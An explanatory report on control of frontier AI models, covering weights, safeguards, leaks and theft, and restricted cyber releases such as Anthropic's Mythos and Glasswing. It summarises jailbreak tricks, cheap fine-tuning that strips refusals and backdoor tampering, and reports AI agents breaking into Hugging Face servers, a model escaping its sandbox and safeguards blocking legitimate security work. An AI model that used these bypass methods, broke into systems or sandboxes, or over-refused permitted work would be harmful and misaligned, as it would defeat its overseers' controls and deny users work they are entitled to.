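# Who controls a powerful AI system when it is restricted, leaked, stolen or sabotaged

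## What it means to control an AI system

Control of an AI system is the practical ability to decide who uses it, what they may do with it and when that use ends. The company that trains the system, its developer, starts with full control because the finished system is a set of files on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can lose part of that control if a government orders it to cut off customers, an employee leaks the files, a foreign intelligence service steals them, or the developer publishes them itself. People have argued publicly over access since at least 2019, when the American developer OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. The argument has since widened to include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

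### Weights and access

A current AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The numbers that govern these calculations are the model's weights. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, and a program, rather than a person, repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. In a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described weights as encoding what a model has learned.

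A file of weights does nothing by itself. Running the model (inference) also takes software that carries out the calculations and enough computing power, on the user's own machines or rented ones. Training is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, puts the cost for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the result of that spending and pays only to run the model.

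Most users have hosted access to a model, without access to its weights. They use a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". Most developers who publish weights withhold their training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach licence restrictions. Developers can also choose intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or letting customers adapt a hosted model without seeing its weights.

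### Safeguards and ways around them

Safeguards are the measures that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are trained into the model's weights. After the main training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further towards answers with high ratings, so that it learns to refuse, for example, a request for bomb instructions. Other safeguards operate outside the model while it runs. A smaller AI system called a safety classifier blocks requests and answers that look dangerous, and the developer watches accounts for signs of abuse. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use these outside safeguards, so a person with a downloaded copy can leave them out.

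A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues list tricks that include putting the request in Morse code, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task across several innocent-looking conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer of a hosted model can respond with a fix that applies to every user at once.

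Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on additional data. Companies use it for ordinary purposes such as legal drafting or medical note-taking, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch, but it can also remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an older Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues, who needed roughly a hundred examples for a similar attack. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not fully prevent this, because some developers offer fine-tuning through the API, and Zhan and colleagues used such access to remove protections from a closed model. The developer can withdraw that access, but nobody can repair altered copies of public weights. Users can also weaken a model's safety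 training by accident while adapting it for another purpose, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls on evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Safeguards on a hosted model also restrict honest users. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. According to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models for the investigation instead.

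### Four powers

Control of an AI model consists of the powers to run it, change it, monitor its use and withdraw it. Different parties can hold these powers at the same time, as may happen when an insurance company uses a model to summarise claims letters.

If the insurer has hosted access, it sends each letter to the developer's servers and receives a summary back. The insurer can run the model only while its account is open and the developer keeps the model in service. It can steer the model with written instructions, and fine-tune it if the developer allows that, but the developer can add a classifier or replace the model with a new version. The developer can also monitor the traffic. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found customers using Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts.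 The developer can also shut one account, remove one capability or retire the model for everybody.

Suppose instead that the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on machines in its own building. It can keep using the model for as long as those machines last, even if the developer shuts down. It can fine-tune the weights as it likes, including to change what the model refuses to do. The letters, which contain medical details, never leave the building, so the developer can't see how the model is used. This privacy is a common reason for choosing the arrangement. Only the insurer can delete its copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model. The insurer is also responsible for upkeep. If the developer discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the insurer has to notice and install it.

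Others can still have some control over a model after its weights are released. A licence may forbid certain uses, though NTIA warned that such terms can be hard to enforce. Large models also need more computing power than many firms own. An insurer that rents machines from a cloud company depends on that company to keep them running, even if it can move the weights to another supplier. A government that wants to stop a very large open-weight model from running would therefore do better to approach the data centres than to search for copies of the weights.

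### Events that shift control

Eight kinds of event can move these powers from one party to another or suspend them. Whether anyone can reverse the change depends mostly on whether a copy of the weights, or a model trained on the original's answers, is outside the developer's control.

| Event | What happens | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer limits who may use a model, or for what. | Yes. The developer can lift the limit. |
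| State order | A government compels a developer or cloud company to cut off or limit access. | Yes, if the government withdraws the order or a court strikes it down. |
| Leak | Someone who has the weights legitimately passes them on without permission. | No, once others have copied the files. |
| Theft | An outsider, perhaps with inside help, takes a copy of the weights. | No, in practice. The developer still has the model, and so does the thief. |
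| Distillation | Someone trains a second model on the answers of the first. It is unauthorized if it breaks the provider's terms. | Only for the future. The provider can close accounts but cannot take back answers or the model that came from them. |
| Tampering | Someone secretly alters a model or its training, for instance to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). | Yes on a hosted model, if the developer detects the change and has a clean version. Downloaded copies keep the flaw. |
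| Disabling attack | A cyberattack or a physical attack stops a developer from training or running a model. | Yes, with time and money, provided that a copy of the weights survives. |
| Open release | The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. | No. |

Leaks and thefts both put a model's weights in unauthorized hands, but leaked weights tend to spread further. A leaker often publishes the weights, and then anyone can get them. A thief has reason to keep quiet, so there may be few copies and the developer may not know they exist. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but some thefts may have gone undetected or undisclosed. Distillation differs from both because the copier gets an imitation of the model's abilities rather than its weights.

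Open release is the only irreversible event on the list that a developer chooses. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but can never make a widely downloaded model hosted-only again. Reversible events can also do lasting harm. If a state order cuts off a hospital's model for a week, restoring access does not undo any harm the outage caused.

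It also matters whether the company acted or one person in it did. When a company publishes weights, its managers have decided to do so, usually after some testing, and outsiders can press for a different decision or a legislature can regulate it beforehand. An insider with access to the files can release them alone, against company policy, and only the company's internal security can prevent it. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American think tank RAND, discussed such insiders as one of many ways weights can be stolen in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The same distinction applies to tampering, since one engineer may add a backdoor secretly or management may order it.

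Sometimes an unauthorized act does what the company already planned to do. In 2022 the developer Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and intended to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Stability AI would have given up control of the model anyway, but the leak took away its choice of when to do so and the time it could have spent watching how people used the hosted version first.

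### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, chiefly its weights), but the company published only a version with 117 million. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it withheld the full model because people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. In May it published a version about three times as large as the first, shared the bigger ones with selected partners, and named the method "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one. It later published a version with 774 million parameters, then released the full weights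 in November, nine months after the announcement.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four different ideologies. The delay had never depended on OpenAI alone. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a 2019 item in the newsletter The Batch, reported that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had replicated GPT-2 in August. OpenAI had expected some of this, and had claimed from the start only that withholding the weights would limit who reproduced the model first and give researchers more time for discussion. By that modest standard, the experiment did roughly what OpenAI had said it would.

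In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, classed GPT-2's release as selective disclosure, because OpenAI chose which files to hand over and then had no control over what happened to them. Limiting the release by model size was also crude, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at harmful tasks. Shevlane proposed an alternative based on the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without owning it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the information and lets people use the tool within limits, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

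Such an arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case, and it could monitor users and block any who broke the rules. It could also change the rules later, which a developer who has handed over the model's files cannot do. Under structured access, the developer therefore keeps most of the powers to change, monitor and withdraw. Shevlane acknowledged the objection that this concentrates power in companies with commercial interests, and replied that governments or independent bodies could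 set the terms of access instead.

### Why states take an interest

Governments now want a say in those terms, and cyber capability shows why. A model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software helps both the owner who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for such flaws, reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A state that takes this seriously has a stake in all four powers. It wants its own defenders to run the best models, rivals to go without them, someone to watch for attacks in preparation, and a way to cut off an attacker. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to restrict its model Claude Mythos Preview made these interests visible. RAND's *Highly Secure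 Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) set out a design for data centers that would only run trained models and would meet Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, which means protection against the most capable state attackers.

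## Restricting access: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and decided not to offer it to the public. About 50 organizations could use the model through a new programme, Project Glasswing, to find and repair weaknesses in software that many people depend on.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at attacking computers. Most software contains mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. A working attack on a vulnerability is called an exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major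 operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, a program that many applications use to play video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic expected these skills to spread soon, possibly to people who weren't committed to using them safely. If the companies that maintain the most important software fixed its flaws before then, attackers using later models would have fewer flaws to exploit. A patch (a correction to a program) protects every user who installs it, so giving a few dozen organizations early access could in principle protect far more people than would ever use the model.

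Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Members had only hosted access, through Anthropic's API or a cloud platform, so Anthropic kept all its powers over the model.

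### Tests of the model's cyber skills

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by testing whether they could exploit vulnerabilities that Opus had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since patched. Opus produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted these results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

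The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. It first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

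The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network.

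AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts is a small sample, so chance may explain some of the gap between three successes and six.

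The simulations were also easier than many real targets. They had no human defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's claim about finding and exploiting flaws in the world's most important software, but AISI, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the model.

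### Unauthorized use in April

According to news reports in April 2026, a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day of the announcement. They reached it through a contractor's computing environment. At that time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, reportedly had no access.

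The outsiders had hosted access rather than a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it noticed them. The incident still exposed a weakness in restricting access, because Anthropic depends on every member organization's employees, contractors and passwords to keep outsiders out. The programme needs many members to protect a wide range of software, but each new member makes it harder to police.

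### From one programme to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Serving them would require safeguards strong and precise enough to separate attack from defence, which, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had.

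A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the roughly 200 organizations already in the programme. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked risky cyber and biology requests. Anthropic's product head Dianne Penn explained in CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* that if a student asked Fable to find vulnerabilities in software, it would refuse and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

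This release seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement a week earlier that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic probably accepted a less precise safeguard, since a filter that blocks most cyber requests can work without distinguishing defenders from attackers. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Penn described the launch settings as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that they would divert some legitimate security work. Honest security workers outside the programme therefore get the weaker model.

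Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards around Fable keep the public from using Mythos's cyber skills. A jailbreak that defeated those safeguards could give any subscriber much of what Anthropic reserved for vetted members. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that a US export-control order interrupted access to both products later in June, and that Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organizations at the end of the month.

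In August Anthropic began letting security companies build Mythos 5 into products with one fixed task, such as suggesting patches, for customers without direct access to the model. The customer submits code and receives patches, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the risk comes from a user who can steer the model towards a harmful goal. This goes further than Shevlane's idea of structured access, since the customer gets neither the weights nor a conversation with the model. Anthropic also began running its own code-checking product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5 for business customers.

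The present system dates from 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. It announced the change in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants now choose among three tiers, and Anthropic set out the conditions in a guide to the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
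|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations; one person for an individual |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 |

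Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Applicants for the two higher tiers must have background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). These requirements address the kind of access that outsiders gained in April, though that incident may not have prompted them. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into that tier.

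Members can run Mythos only for approved purposes, and they need separate permission to use it on work for customers. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government now helps decide who gets the fewest restrictions, but Anthropic keeps the daily powers to change, monitor and withdraw the model.

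Anthropic has also been relaxing restrictions on the public version. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model with different safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work.

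### OpenAI's restricted release of Astra

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. By June it was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, Axios reported. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

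Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ordinary programming and writing abilities, and took 63 days to release a public model of the same class. OpenAI separated the cyber capabilities from the rest at launch, so ordinary customers waited only days. Both companies ended up offering a filtered model to the public and a less filtered one to vetted users.

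It is hard to tell from published scores which company is restricting the more dangerous capability. Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. But the two developers used different tasks, so the scores do not show which model is better.

### What defenders found and fixed

On 22 May, in its first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that its partners had, by their own count, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

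Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. This part of the work has had more outside checking. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). If the reviewed sample is representative, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

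Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. It gave several reasons. Many reports were recent, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. Some patches appear without a public notice, so Anthropic may have missed them. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports when Willison quoted him in April.

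A survey of some Glasswing partners counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times as large, because the survey covered few partners. Outsiders cannot check the survey figure the way the security firms checked the open-source findings.

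In November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, published a much less flattering account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings, and on 2 November it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity called this a "staggering failure".

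The ledger's fix rate of about 0.6% makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the findings were not yet public and the ledger leaves out what partners such as Mozilla repaired in their own products. It may also miss fixes in open-source software, since Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Yet even of the 7,349 findings it had made public, Anthropic had marked only about 3% as fixed. The quality of some reports was also in doubt. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that left more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports on curl, the curl project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

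Partners who owned their code and had staff to repair it could therefore make good use of early access, but volunteer projects often received more reports than they could handle. Until a flaw is repaired, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. At least some of these were probably flaws that someone else had also reported to the maintainers, and the next person to find one might be an attacker.

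### How much time the restriction bought

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and a simplified example shows how long it may have lasted. Suppose a company that makes web-server software got access on 7 April and confirmed a serious flaw a week later. Anthropic reported that the serious bugs Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, so the company would have a patch ready on about 28 April. Its customers would still have to install it.

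GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement and five days before this patch. If GPT-5.5 could find and exploit the same flaw, the head start was too short. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. If it was the first released model that could exploit the flaw, customers had six weeks to install the patch. Open-weight models have tended to trail the leading closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so one with abilities similar to Mythos would arrive between early August and early November 2026, at least three months after the patch.

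These figures measure different things. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one simulated network, but the later version did better, and the result does not show that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws in real software. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had stricter guardrails than the version for vetted researchers. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 16 days even on the strictest comparison.

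Fable 5 belonged to the same class of model as Mythos Preview, but its safeguards blocked the skills an attacker would want most. Fable's release therefore did not end the head start over anyone who could not get past those safeguards. The 63 days are a better measure of how long the public waited for the model's other abilities.

An open-weight model would matter more, because whoever downloads it can remove its safeguards. But the lag of four to seven months is based on measures of general ability, and a model can catch up in mathematics or general programming before it does in finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic forecast a later date. On 2 June it said it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

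Limited evidence from the end of the August-to-November window suggests that open models had not fully caught up at finding vulnerabilities. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) quoted Brad Medairy, who runs the national cybersecurity business of the US contractor Booz Allen. Citing his company's research, he described finding vulnerabilities as a "clear U.S. advantage over other global models". His remark is relevant to open models because many of the strongest come from Chinese developers. However, Booz Allen was a Glasswing member, and Medairy was comparing countries rather than open and closed models. An open model could also trail the latest Mythos and still match April's Mythos Preview, which is the relevant benchmark for this calculation. Running an open-weight model on AISI's simulated networks would be a more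 direct test.

The value of the head start also depends on whether defenders used it to patch flaws. A flaw patched in May is much less useful to an attacker in November, but one that a maintainer hasn't yet fixed is as useful as ever. By that standard, Glasswing protected Firefox more than it protected many volunteer projects.

### Objections to selective access

One objection is that a private company should not choose who gets protection. Axios reported that organizations lobbied Anthropic behind the scenes for access in the two months after the April announcement, and security firms that got it could offer services that their competitors could not. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. The company has since published conditions for each tier and brought the US government into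 the Specialized reviews. That gives a public authority some say, but applicants from other countries may see the US government as a second gatekeeper that is not accountable to their voters. Anthropic still decides who gets access, though under the current rules a rejected applicant may reapply after seven days.

Foreign and smaller defenders also had to wait. Nearly all the launch partners were large American companies, but attackers target other organisations too. Anthropic replies, in part, that it could not vet everyone at once and that it started with software whose failure would hurt the most people. A hospital that never uses Mythos still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw in the systems it runs. This argument is weaker for the hospital's own specialist software, which no launch partner maintains. The Linux Foundation, itself a partner, made a related argument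 in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, presenting the programme as a way to help open-source maintainers who might face a large number of AI-discovered flaws.

The gap in access has since narrowed. The June expansion reached NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. Independent researchers with a paid Claude account and government ID have been able to apply for Defense Access only since October, six months after the largest technology companies got the model. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. American agencies that work in the government section of Amazon's cloud could not use Mythos there until 30 November.

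Critics also suspected that the restriction was advertising. Expansión's *Anthropic lanza Fable 5, su IA más potente con restricciones por ciberseguridad* (2026) recalled that the April announcement had drawn accusations of "marketing of fear". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details of its data. Anthropic had a commercial interest in such publicity, since by June it was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public.

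Anthropic says it withheld the missing details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which is why the industry normally waits. That reason was stronger in June, when many reports were still within the 90-day period, than it would be for a flaw reported in April and still secret in November. Several companies with access confirmed the model's abilities, but many of them were also receiving free usage. AISI's tests are better evidence. They support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models in April, but they also partly support Schneier, because GPT-5.5 soon equalled Mythos Preview's first result. Willison accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he still thought the caution was justified because maintainers with nothing to sell were reporting a sharp rise in real flaws found by AI.

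Garrity gave a different reason to doubt the danger. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities he credited to Anthropic, he knew of only two that attackers had exploited. So the flaws Anthropic disclosed have caused little known harm so far. This is weaker evidence of what attackers would have done with Mythos itself, because defenders found these flaws first and could patch many of them before the details became public.

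## A government order to cut off access: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

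### From release to restoration

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but older Claude models stayed in service.

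Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners, but left the restriction on Fable in place. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

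### How an export rule reached people inside the country

Export controls let a government decide which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. If an item needs a licence, the exporter must get one from BIS before sending it. Exporting it without a licence can bring civil and criminal penalties.

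Most licence requirements appear in published rules, but BIS can also write privately to one company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The directive to Anthropic was one of these letters. It covered any export or transfer of the two models to any foreign person in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

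The letter applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the designer could show the same blueprints to an Indian engineer with a green card.

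Suppose an insurer in Ohio uses Fable through the API to summarise claims letters, and one of its employees is a Brazilian on a work visa. Anthropic can see that requests come from the insurer's account, but not which employee sent each one. It can estimate where a request comes from, and ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* noted that blocking by place is technically simpler than blocking by nationality. But a geographic block would leave the Brazilian in Ohio with access and cut off an American on a business trip to Paris. To comply precisely, Anthropic would have needed proof of status from every individual user, and every business customer would have had to sort its staff by status. That might be possible over several months, but the order took effect at once.

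The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### The authority in the letter

Commerce did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

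Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) and asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

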